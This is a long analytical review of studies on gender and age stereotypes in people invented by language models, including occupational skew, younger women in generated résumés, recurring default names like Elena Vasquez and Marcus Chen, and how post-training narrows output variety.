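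*When LLMs Imagine People* let the model choose both gender and job. Its prompt asked for 20 "diverse user profiles" at a time, each with eight fields, including name, gender, education, social class and occupation. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 10,000 personas from each of nine OpenAI and three Mistral models. Because the prompt asked for diversity and each reply contained 20 people, the results may not carry over to requests for a single person.

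All 12 models show the same broad pattern. Men cluster in engineering, skilled manual work, business and finance, and driving. Women cluster in creative and design work, healthcare, media and publishing, and "Marketing & HR". The result is hard to apply to HR because that last category combines two fields. A model that generated many female marketing managers and no female HR managers would score the same as one that did the reverse.

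The L1 gap (the summed differences between men's and women's job shares) runs from 54 points in GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano to 90 in Mistral Medium. Half the gap is the share of women who would have to change job category to match the men's distribution. That share is 27% in the two most balanced models and 45% in Mistral Medium. In GPT-4.1, 7% of men and 7% of women work in engineering, but IT and software form a separate category, so this equality does not extend to software developers.

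The audit's main measure is Cramér's V, which measures how closely two attributes are linked. It ranges from 0, when gender and job are unrelated, to 1, when they are linked as closely as possible. The researchers rescale it so that 1 marks the usual threshold for a large effect, which means scores can exceed 1. For gender and job, GPT-5 nano has the lowest score (0.78) and GPT-5 mini the highest (1.13). When nine people compared charts of these two models' personas without knowing which was which, all nine rated GPT-5 mini as more biased.

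OpenAI's newer models score worse than GPT-4. The score fell from 1.00 in GPT-3.5 to 0.80 in GPT-4, then rose to 0.94 in GPT-4o, 1.00 in GPT-4.1 and 1.07 in GPT-5. Only GPT-5 mini scores higher than GPT-5, so GPT-5's realistic share of women among nurses is a poor guide to its other job choices.

The two measures rank the models differently, probably because the L1 gap covers only men and women, while Cramér's V also includes non-binary personas. GPT-5 mini puts 41% of its non-binary personas in IT and software, which would raise its Cramér's V without affecting its L1 gap. Mistral Medium puts 57% of its non-binary personas in creative and design work.

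Both measures also depend on the job categories. GPT-5 sorted the models' job titles into 18 groups, which people then checked. GPT-5 mini alone had produced 1,977 different titles. Grouping the titles makes the models comparable, but it hides differences within a group. If a model made all its male healthcare workers doctors and all its female ones nurses, neither measure would show it.

### Graduates with a stated background

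A model may rely less on gender when the prompt includes more information about the person. In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest a job for each of 24 invented Italian graduates under 35, half of them women. Each profile gave a broad field of experience (cognitive, socio-relational or technical) and a junior or senior level. The researchers ran every profile three times through the ChatGPT website, which produced 72 suggestions.

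Job titles did not differ significantly by gender (p = 0.27). Product, data and research jobs went to 12 women and 12 men. HR jobs went to five women and one man, and operations, technical and manufacturing jobs to three women and six men. Both differences follow the stereotype, but the study is too small to support firm conclusions about them. If six HR suggestions fell at random on 36 answers for women and 36 for men, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 20% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with no gender difference in HR and with quite a large one.

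GPT-5 did describe men and women in different words (p = 0.002). It gave three adjectives per answer, or 216 in all. It used relational and emotional adjectives, such as "empathetic", 27 times for women and 11 times for men, and adjectives of leadership and influence 13 times for women and 25 times for men. The p-value is somewhat too low, because the test treats three answers about the same profile as independent. Still, a persona set with a balanced mix of jobs could have stereotyped biographies, which a count of genders per job would miss.

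These results are much milder than Claude's 95.2%. A likely reason is the additional information in the prompt, since a field of experience rules out many jobs and a first name doesn't. The two studies also used different models and very different sample sizes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prompt.

### HR staff and heads of HR

In BLS data from recent years, women are roughly three-quarters of human resources managers and a similar share of human resources workers, such as recruiters. The BLS doesn't count heads of HR separately from other HR managers, some of whom run only a small team within a larger department. Still, given these figures, a woman as head of HR is an unremarkable persona. A model's personas would be skewed if nearly every head of HR were a woman, or if the only women executives were in HR.

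The fitted curves in the previous section suggest that the first of these is likely. For a job that is 75% female, they predict that women will make up more than 99% of the personas from GPT-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium, and about 84% of those from Gemini 2.5. The curves are based on other occupations, and individual jobs can lie far from them. For example, Gemini's engineers are mostly women.

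The most direct evidence on HR is a second experiment by Ullasci and colleagues. They gave GPT-5 the text of 114 job advertisements from LinkedIn in Italy and asked it to describe the ideal candidate for each, including whether the candidate was female or male. The advertisements covered 19 job titles, with three junior and three senior vacancies for each title. GPT-5 made every ideal candidate in HR a woman and every one in operations, technical and manufacturing jobs a man.

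The two HR titles on the list are talent acquisition specialist (a recruiter) and HR business partner, who advises managers in one part of a company. They account for 12 advertisements, six of them senior. If each candidate had a 75% chance of being a woman, all 12 would be women only about 3% of the time. So GPT-5 probably exaggerates the share of women in HR, although the 75% figure is from the United States and the advertisements are from Italy. The technical titles include process engineer, so the experiment is also evidence that GPT-5 pairs men with engineering.

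"Senior" here means at least five years of experience, which is far from running a department. The result therefore shows only that GPT-5 still chose women when an HR vacancy asked for more experience.

The ideal candidate was a man for 81 of the 114 advertisements (71%), whereas stories about workers have a surplus of women. The phrase "ideal candidate" may favour men, or the difference may come from the list of jobs, which contains many technical, consulting and sales roles. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies existing bias, but they compare the 71% only with an even split. To show amplification, they would need to compare it with the actual share of men in these Italian jobs.

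Other evidence on seniority does not suggest that models keep women out of top jobs. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given only a name, 21.4% of the women it described were executives, compared with at most 4.8% of the men, because the rest were engineers. When the prompt stated gender, 18% of the women Command R+ described were CEOs, though that is only nine people. In the audit of 12 models, gender is much more weakly linked to social class than to occupation, with scores between 0.33 and 0.60. Social class is only a rough proxy for rank at work, and none of these figures shows which departments the female executives run.

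### Choosing between software engineers

Evidence that models prefer men for senior engineering jobs is weaker than it may appear. In *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?*, Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda (2025) had GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot choose candidates for four software engineering vacancies, from junior to lead. They used 150 profiles for each model: 50 originals, 50 copies with the gender swapped, and 50 neutral versions without names or gendered pronouns. The swapped copies made the gendered pool exactly half male, so the study measures how models select from a balanced pool and doesn't show which genders they would give to candidates they invented.

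Each model picked five candidates per vacancy. From the gendered profiles, GPT-4 chose 12 men and 8 women in total, and Copilot chose 13 men and 7 women. The researchers describe these choices as biased towards men, but a group of five cannot be split evenly, and six of the eight groups were as balanced as possible, at three to two. Twenty coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time.

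The neutral profiles suggest how much such counts can vary. They contained no names or pronouns, yet 13 of GPT-4's 20 choices were profiles that had originally described women. If the originals were split about evenly by gender, this imbalance is larger than the one in the gendered profiles.

When the researchers then asked for the single best candidate, GPT-4 chose a woman for the junior vacancy and men for the other three. Copilot chose a woman all four times, but only because it always picked the first name on its own list. Four vacancies are too few for either result to establish a link between gender and seniority.

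The pictures are more one-sided. Bano and colleagues also had both systems draw the selected candidates, and GPT-4's image tool drew every candidate with a neutral profile as a man. Adding a generated portrait to a gender-neutral biography could therefore reintroduce the male default.

### What models assume from a job

Models also fill in details about real users, and a user's job is often one of the few facts the models have. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote or collected 150 personas to act as users and gave the models three facts about each, usually an occupation and one or two hobbies. The models then did six tasks for these users, such as suggesting a birthday gift or describing their home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users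 by how well the three facts supported each claim.

On average, 41.6% of a model's claims went beyond the evidence. Stereotypes about a group or occupation made up 10.5% of all claims, and inventions with no support made up 31.1%. A typical stereotype was that a software engineer's flat must have a modern, functional design. The share of unsupported claims was 27.0% for the gift task, where a model can use a stated hobby, and 57.8% for the home task, where it has no information. Asking for a full biography from a job title resembles the home task, although a persona is meant to have invented details, which would be a fault in a user profile.

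A third of the personas fitted common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, a third defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights competitively, and a third were neutral. Stereotyped claims made up 12.7% of the total for personas that fitted stereotypes and 7.6% for those that defied them. Unusual facts may leave less room for stereotypes, so adding one or two to a persona prompt might reduce stereotyping, but nobody has tested this for gender or age.

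Sun and colleagues do not report claims about gender or age separately from other claims. Some of their three-fact sets also include details that hint at gender, such as a girlfriend. Their results show that current models readily assume things about people from their jobs, but not how often a job title alone leads a model to assume someone's gender or age.

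## How old are generated professionals, and are the women younger?

Generated professionals tend to be in their late twenties or thirties, several years younger than the typical US worker, and few are near retirement age. In the one large experiment that compared generated men and women in the same jobs, the women were one to two years younger. It is hard to tell how much of that gap is an error, because official tables do not give the ages of men and women separately for each occupation.

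### Younger than the workforce

The median employed person in the United States was 42.2 years old in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for ten user personas in a single request. The personas' ages ranged from 27 to 50 and averaged 35.9. All ten had office jobs in technology, business or management, including a software engineer, an HR manager and a CEO.

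These jobs do not explain the low average age. Eight of the ten have a fairly close match in the BLS table, and the median ages for those eight average 43.0. The median age for chief executives is 52.2, so GPT-4o's CEO is younger than that even if the CEO is the oldest of the ten.

The ages also vary too little. Their standard deviation is 7.4 years, while the BLS age bands for 2025 imply about 14 years for US managers and professionals. Nearly a quarter of those workers are 55 or older, but none of the ten personas is. Ten people drawn at random from this workforce would all be aged 25 to 54 only about 3% of the time. However, one reply is weak evidence of how a model usually responds, and the ten personas are not independent, since GPT-4o alternated between men and women throughout.

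Lazik and colleagues also asked ten researchers in human-computer interaction to write one persona each. The personas ranged from 10 to 72 years old, with an average age of 51.4, and seven of the ten were men. They are a poor baseline for a workforce, but they include a pupil, a firefighter and several retirees, the kinds of people missing from GPT-4o's list.

Raising the average age of generated professionals would not be enough to produce a realistic share of older workers. Suppose a model's accountants average 44, close to the real median of 44.4, with a standard deviation of 7 years. If their ages follow a bell curve, about 6% are 55 or older, compared with 26% of accountants in the 2024 BLS data.

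### Personas built from personality tests

*The Personality Trap* found even younger personas. The researchers gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no answers. For each one, the model wrote a biography of the person and filled in fields such as age, gender and occupation. The personas' average ages were 28 to 32, at least ten years below the US workforce median. Most personas lived in large US cities and worked in fields that require a degree.

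GPT-4o, not real people, had filled in the questionnaires while simulating a group of university students with an average age of about 19. The five models saw only the answers, so they had to choose the ages themselves, though answers typical of students might suggest a young person. The paper does not publish the spread of ages, so it is unclear whether these personas were all close to 30 or only averaged 30.

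The models disagreed far more about gender. All five received the same questionnaires, yet one produced only men and another produced 91% women.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | Non-binary when psychoticism is maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
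| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The shares barely changed when the first experiment was repeated ten times, so the differences come from the models rather than chance. They are also much larger than any plausible effect of the answers, since 79% of the simulated students were women.

For the last column, the researchers changed the answers to give every person the highest score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Most of the personas from GPT-4o and Claude then became non-binary, while the share of men among Llama 3.1 70B's personas rose from 78% to 94%. Maximising neuroticism, a tendency to worry and have mood swings, had smaller effects, raising the share of women from 88% to 98% in Claude and from 22% to 30% in Llama 3.1 70B.

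The paper warns that linking non-binary people to psychoticism could portray them as disordered. The link may come partly from the questionnaire, which asks whether marriage should be abolished and whether the person prefers their own way to the rules. Claude and GPT-4o may associate being non-binary with unconventional opinions more than with aggression, which would still be a stereotype, though a less hostile one. Either way, adding a personality to a persona prompt can change the gender mix, much as adding a degree did in OLMo 3.

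### An age gap within the same job

The best evidence on age and gender together comes from *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, which Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan published in *Nature* in 2025. They had GPT-4o mini write résumés for applicants in 54 occupations, mostly in science, technology, the arts, education and health. Each résumé had to include a date of birth, a graduation date and years of relevant experience.

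The largest part of the experiment used named applicants. The researchers chose 16 women's and 16 men's names and requested 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total. They matched the two groups of names for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them. Matching for age is essential because some first names are common in only one generation and would themselves suggest an age.

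Compared with résumés for men in the same occupation, those for women had:

- an age 1.6 years lower
- a graduation date 1.3 years more recent
- 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience

These figures largely describe one difference, because younger people have usually graduated more recently and worked for less time. The women's shorter work experience is therefore not separate evidence that the model associates women with less experience. If anything, the experience gap is smaller than the age gap would suggest.

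Guilbeault and colleagues also requested 2,700 résumés without giving a name or gender. Compared with the candidates in these résumés, the women were younger and the men were older, so both differences contribute to the age gap.

A third version of the prompt, the closest to an ordinary persona request, gave no name and asked the model to choose and state whether the applicant was male or female. Men were 1.3 years older than women in the same occupation and had graduated 1.2 years earlier. The age gap therefore does not depend on the 32 names. This comparison covers only occupations in which the model generated both men and women.

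### Is a gap of one or two years large?

All of these differences are highly statistically significant, but with 34,560 résumés, even a gap of a few months would be. There is also less evidence than the number of résumés suggests, because they use only 16 names for each gender. The regression for the named applicants controls for name as well as occupation, but it is unclear how. Every name belongs to one gender, so a regression with a separate term for each name could not fully separate the effect of gender from the effects of individual names. The version in which the model chose the gender avoids this problem, so its estimate of 1.3 years is safer.

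An average age gap of 1.3 years is very small compared with the spread of ages among real workers. If ages in an occupation have a standard deviation of 14 years and men are on average 1.3 years older, a randomly chosen man is older than a randomly chosen woman about 53% of the time. A reader would not notice this difference in a set of ten or twenty personas.

The model's own ages probably vary much less. The published statistics allow a rough estimate. Dividing the gap of 1.3 years by its t-statistic of 17.3 gives a standard error of 0.075. For two groups of equal size with $n$ résumés in total, the standard deviation within each group is about

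$$s \approx \frac{\text{standard error} \times \sqrt{n}}{2} = \frac{0.075 \times \sqrt{2500}}{2} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

Unequal groups would make the estimate smaller still. The estimate is indirect and assumes that the researchers used ordinary standard errors. If it is roughly right, GPT-4o mini gives nearly the same age to everyone of the same gender in the same job. A gap of 1.3 years is then large relative to the spread in ages, and a random man is older than a random woman about 69% of the time.

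For someone making a few personas for a design workshop, the missing 25- and 60-year-olds probably matter more than the age difference between men and women. Both matter for someone generating thousands of résumés as training or test data, because a classifier could pick up a small but regular difference in birth years.

### How the same model scored the résumés

In the second stage, Guilbeault and colleagues gave each résumé back to GPT-4o mini with the job title and asked for a score from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher. The correlation between age and score was 0.27, so age accounts for about 7% (0.27²) of the variation in scores.

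Some occupations may have both older applicants and higher scores, which could explain part of this correlation. When the researchers controlled for occupation and name, each additional year of age added 0.04 points. At that rate, an applicant 30 years older would score about 1.2 points higher, and being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by less than a tenth of a point.

Age also raised men's scores more than women's, by an extra 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men, so the result is not a general preference for men. The screening audit *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that most models from 2024 onwards slightly favour women.

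The fitted scores in the analysis of age and gender all lie in the mid to high nineties on a scale of 100, so a difference of about one point could move an applicant several places in a ranking. The researchers did not measure how many people would gain or lose a place on a shortlist, so the practical effect is unknown.

The experiment also cannot show that the model rewards age itself, because older applicants' résumés usually describe more experience, which a recruiter would also value. Changing only the birth date, or only the name, would separate these explanations. The second stage does show that one model's assumptions about age and gender can reappear in its own ratings, with effects that are clearly detectable but mostly small.

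### Younger women in pictures and text

Guilbeault and colleagues argue that the age gap comes from the internet data used to train models. They found that women were shown as younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "doctor" and general roles such as "neighbour", and paid people to judge the gender and age group of each face. The women were judged to be on average 0.37 of a step younger than the men on a seven-step scale, where each adult step covers 7 to 20 years. In Wikipedia images the difference was 0.71 of a step.

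Ages judged from faces could be wrong, for example because of make-up or photo editing, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in images from the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Errors in judging age can't explain these gaps, but the gaps probably reflect who becomes famous in film and television more than how people picture an accountant.

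For text, the researchers examined GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 2019 model. Language models represent words and phrases as points in a many-dimensional space, where similar meanings are close together. The researchers measured how close each of the 3,495 categories was to sentences about men or women, and to sentences about young or old people. Categories closer to men also tended to be closer to old age, with a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were among the youngest and most female, and "chairman of the board" was among the oldest and most male.

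This correlation compares categories, so it does not establish that the model represents a female chemist as younger than a male one. It could arise largely because people associate senior positions with men and with older people. The résumé experiment is better evidence of a gap within a job. The two results are consistent, but they do not prove that internet text caused the gap in GPT-4o mini, whose training data is not public.

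People make similar assumptions. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants estimated the average age of people in an occupation. Among those who had seen no pictures of the occupation, participants who thought mostly women did the job gave an age 2.15 years lower than those who thought mostly men did. Searching Google for pictures of the occupation widened the difference by 0.84 years. GPT-4o mini's gap of 1.3 to 1.6 years is somewhat smaller than the gap in people's estimates, although the two experiments did not measure exactly the same thing.

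### Are women in these jobs actually younger?

Guilbeault and colleagues call the age gap a distortion because men and women in the US workforce are about the same age. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median age of the labor force, by sex, race, and ethnicity* (2024) supports this overall, with 2023 medians of 41.7 for men and 41.4 for women. In 2003 and 2013, the median was slightly higher for women. Guilbeault and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of women in an occupation and its median age in any year from 2011 to 2023.

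Neither fact shows whether men and women in the *same* occupation are the same age, which is what the résumé experiment compares. Workers in jobs with many women could be as old on average as workers in other jobs, even if the women in each job were younger than the men. The researchers say that data combining age, gender and occupation is unavailable, so they compared the Google images with official figures for five broad industry groups. In the official figures, women were older than men in sales, service and production, but the images showed men as older in all three. The researchers did not make a similar comparison for the résumés.

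Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 2025 show how much the real gap varies. The medians in this table are estimates that assume workers are spread evenly within each published age band.

| Workers in 2025 | Median age of men | Median age of women | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employed people | 42.0 | 41.8 | 0.2 years younger |
| Management, business and financial jobs | 46.0 | 44.2 | 1.8 years younger |
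| Professional jobs | 42.1 | 41.6 | 0.5 years younger |
| Service jobs | 37.6 | 38.7 | 1.1 years older |
| Sales and office jobs | 40.3 | 42.1 | 1.8 years older |

Women and men are close in age across the whole workforce because opposite gaps in different occupations cancel out. A model that made women 1.6 years younger than men would be roughly right for managers but wrong about the direction of the gap for office staff, among whom women are older.

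Most of the 54 occupations in the résumé experiment are professional jobs, for which the real age gap is about half a year in medians and just under a year in averages. GPT-4o mini's gap of 1.6 years is larger than either, so the model probably exaggerates the difference. This conclusion is tentative because the professional group combines very different jobs. In medicine or law, women were rare a few decades ago, so the oldest workers are disproportionately men and a gap of more than 1.6 years would not be surprising.

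The missing baseline could be calculated from anonymised individual records that the US Census Bureau releases from the survey behind the BLS tables, which include each person's age, sex and detailed occupation. Combining several years of records could give reasonable estimates for large occupations such as nurses and software developers, but not for small ones such as harpists and astronauts. Comparing the personas with these estimates would show in which jobs the model exaggerates the gap rather than reproducing it.

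### One model from 2024

The paper dates the résumés to June 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July of that year, so either the month or the model's name is probably slightly wrong. Either way, the results describe a small model that is now more than two years old. The age gap may have changed since then, as the gender results did.

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer model. The closest is *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), which examines German résumés written by several model families. It found no systematic difference between men's and women's résumés in length or in use of words associated with assertiveness and warmth. This is mildly reassuring about style, but it is not evidence about age.

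A replication might not require new résumés. Van der Linden and colleagues collected profiles that give the age and gender of more than a million personas, some of them from models released in 2025. The Gemini 2.5 profiles would be the most useful, because the other three models generated enough men and women to compare in only a few jobs.

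## Why do models settle on the same few people?

A language model invents a person by sampling from many possibilities, but post-training tends to concentrate the probability on a few of them. If the profile starts with a name, nearly every persona can end up with the gender of the most likely name. Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training provide good evidence for this concentration. There is much less evidence on why the most likely name is a woman's in one model and a man's in another.

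### How separate requests return the same person

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score $z_i$, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

A model starts every new conversation with the same probabilities for each name and no record of its earlier replies. This would be harmless if the probabilities matched the workforce. A model that gave women's names a total probability of 20% for a software developer would produce about 200 women in 1,000 requests. But if it gives one name a probability of 99%, about 990 of the 1,000 developers will have that name.

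Always giving the most likely answer is a good strategy when each guess is scored separately. If 80% of developers are men, someone guessing a random developer's gender will be right 80% of the time by always saying "man", but only 68% of the time by saying "man" in a random 80% of guesses. An invented person has no correct gender, but training that scores replies one at a time gives a model little reason to vary them.

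*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should be equally likely, and more than 94% of the replies gave the same option. In some cases, the favoured option scored more than 14 points above the alternative, which makes it over a million times as likely at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 would barely help, because the favoured option would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

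### What the name decides

Each token depends on the ones before it. In a profile like Denise Kowalczyk's, the name comes before the gender field, so by the time the model reaches that field, "female" is almost certain. For a given job, the share of women is

$$p = \sum_n P(n) \times P(\text{woman} \mid n)$$

where $P(n)$ is the probability of the name $n$. If one name takes nearly all the probability, $p$ has to be close to 0 or 1. The surname can fix the persona's ethnicity in the same way, and the job can follow from the first name when the prompt leaves it open, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's male engineers.

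*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested 20 models in four languages and describes a name as "a single decision that propagates through an entire story". With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if each model chose equally among only 14 names. Letting the models reason before answering made no difference.

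### Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez

In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel and output only the name, 100 times for each type of character. Voss had noticed that Claude kept suggesting the same names, including the surname Voss. The last column of the table gives the usual gender of the first names.

| Character | Most common name | Different full names | Gender of the 100 names |
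|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Marcus Chen (100) | 1 | 100 men |
| Plumber | Mario Castellano (17) | 46 | 100 men |
| Spaceship pilot | Kira Voss (31) | 32 | 77 women, 18 men, 5 unclear |
| Protagonist | Mara Chen (11) | 55 | 86 women, 8 men, 6 unclear |

Because all hundred answers were identical, the true rate of that answer for this prompt is probably at least 97%. The plumbers have 46 different names, all of them men's, so a persona set can look varied by name and still have no variety in gender.

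*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compared names across successive versions of Claude and GPT, and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 30 prompts that asked for one fictional expert, usually a scientist, and 30 that asked for two. Of the names it tracked, Elena Vasquez was the most common in Claude. The table lists the Claude versions in order of release.

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez, one expert requested | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together, two requested |
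|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

These percentages are imprecise because a single reply changes them by more than three points. The 66% for Sonnet 4 has a 95% range of roughly 49% to 81%. The paper also gives this figure as 67%, which is the same 20 replies rounded differently, and as 73% in a passage about groups of three experts. It describes the decline as steady, but Elena Vasquez became more common again in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The fall from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the fall from nine replies to three between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7.

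A model may use a favourite name less often without its names becoming more varied. Brzozowski and Chung tracked only nine names, so they could have missed a new favourite. Elena Vasquez came after an earlier Claude default, Elena Rodriguez, whom Brzozowski and other colleagues had recovered from models fine-tuned on Claude's text. Sonnet 4.5's choice of name also depends on the job. Marcus Chen appeared in none of its 30 replies about a single expert, but he was the only software developer it produced in Voss's test.

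When a model names two experts, its choice of the second seems to depend on the first. Across the nine versions, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in 26 replies, about twice as many as would be expected if the models had chosen the two names independently. Someone who asks Claude for two scientists may therefore get a woman and a man more often than the results for single experts would suggest.

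### A different default expert in each family

Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies about a single expert. GPT's most common name was Elara Voss, who appeared in at most 23% of replies and wasn't regularly paired with another character. Aris is usually a man's name, while Elena and Elara are women's names, so the default scientist is probably a man in Gemini 2.5 Flash and a woman in Claude Sonnet 4.

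The gender pattern for scientists reverses for software developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gives developers a man's name, while Gemini 2.5's developers in van der Linden and colleagues' audit are mostly women. The prompts and some of the model versions differ, but the reversal makes it unlikely that either model family favors one gender regardless of profession. Replacing one model with another could therefore shift scientists toward one gender and developers toward the other.

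These default names also appear outside test prompts. Brzozowski and Chung searched the web for Claude's pair and found 460 pages with both names in the title or description. Some were fiction, but others presented the two as real. A supposed clinic's staff page used a stock photograph as Elena Vasquez's portrait, and a website about volcanoes introduced the pair as its expert team. The researchers also found 1,655 papers on Zenodo, a public research repository, that claimed to come from two nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the researchers had not searched for her name there. Real people with these names exist, so the name alone does not prove that an expert is invented.

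404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes another case, in which a company offered AI-generated medical research as human work and named an Elena Vasquez as its founder. Brzozowski told the outlet that such pages are now entering the training data of all models, which would make the names less useful for identifying which model wrote a text.

### Favourites that are rare in web text

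One explanation is that models repeat associations from the web text they learned from. There is some direct evidence of this for gender. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared an early OLMo base model, with no post-training, to its public training data. The gender mix of occupations in the model's output closely followed the mix in the data, though with even fewer women.

Web text does not explain the favourite names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story." Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. The table shows how often two of the names occur per million words.

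| Text | Elias | Elara |
|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | 2,428 | 1,221 |
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's web data | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 |

The names are more common in the post-training data than in novels or web fiction, but far rarer than in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data contain any of the 11 words most typical of the generated stories, which include these names and "lighthouse". The share rises from 3.0% in the first stage of post-training to 8.0% in the second and 10.9% in the third. A small number of examples may therefore have had a large effect, especially in the later stages.

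Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without those stories, so they have not shown that the stories caused the pattern. The first row also combines four models, while the training data belongs to only one of them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but have not tested, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves Elias as a safe choice.

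### What post-training changes

The best evidence comes from models whose developers publish both the base version and the later ones. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave several versions of OLMo 3 the same prompts, collected 16 replies to each, and estimated how many meaningfully different replies each set contained. For creative writing, the number fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 after full post-training. The post-trained model's stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons by an AI judge.

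The training data affected when this variety disappeared. Averaged over 15 tasks, one line of OLMo 3 models lost 62% of its variety in the first stage, when it learned to imitate replies from two other models. A line with more varied examples lost 38% in that stage and more later. Models that skipped the imitation and preference stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found that stories became less varied after post-training in several model families, with a larger loss in bigger models. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that themes, emotions and style became more uniform over successive training stages of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Neither study measured names or gender, so their results are evidence of a general loss of variety but don't show that models default to a particular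 kind of person.

The evidence on names is informal. *Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs* (2024) gave models the opening of a fantasy story that stopped just before a character's name, then measured the probabilities of the next token. The top choice had a probability of at most 4% in every base model except Qwen 2.5, where it had 28%. The probabilities were much more concentrated in the post-trained models, several of which were built on these base models. The post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 was skewed to a similar degree as its base model, so a base model can already have a strong favourite, perhaps because its training data included text written by other models.

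Preference training could cause this concentration even if nobody intended it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who rate replies tend to favour those to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. The paper also notes that a loss of variety is not inevitable and that some models are more varied than their target.

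If such a preference led training to square every probability and rescale the results to add up to 1, a job with 80% men would go to 94%. Cubing would take it to 98.5%, and an even split would stay even in both cases. This reproduces the exaggeration in most models, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral switch to mostly women once the real share of women reaches about 37%. For that, the base model would already have to generate too many women, or something else would have to raise their share.

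Concentration on individual names could provide that push. For example, a base model might generate 60% men for a job, spread evenly over 20 names, and 40% women, spread evenly over four. Each man's name would have a probability of 3% and each woman's name 10%. Cubing and rescaling these probabilities would give 88% women. The job would go from mostly male to mostly female because the women's names were less varied, without any general preference for women. This example is hypothetical, but researchers could test this explanation by having a model state the gender before the name and checking whether the share of women changes.

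### Does post-training add women?

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women in their stories to post-training. They contrast GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training and produced stories mostly about men. But GPT-4o was also trained on different text and is almost certainly much larger, so the comparison cannot show that post-training caused the difference.

Gadhia and colleagues provide a better test because their four versions of OLMo 3 share one base model. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female persona were:

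- 2.31 times as high after the model learned to imitate example replies
- 2.77 times as high after it learned from pairs of better and worse replies
- 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

For a job in which the base model generates 50% women, these odds correspond to 70%, 73% and 76%.

Most of the increase comes in the first stage, where the prompt also changed. The base model continued the opening of a first-person description, while the later versions followed an instruction to write about someone, so some of the effect could come from the wording. The three later versions used the same prompt, but the differences between them are small compared with their margins of error. Post-training probably made OLMo 3's personas more female, though by an uncertain amount. The surplus was already present in the base model.

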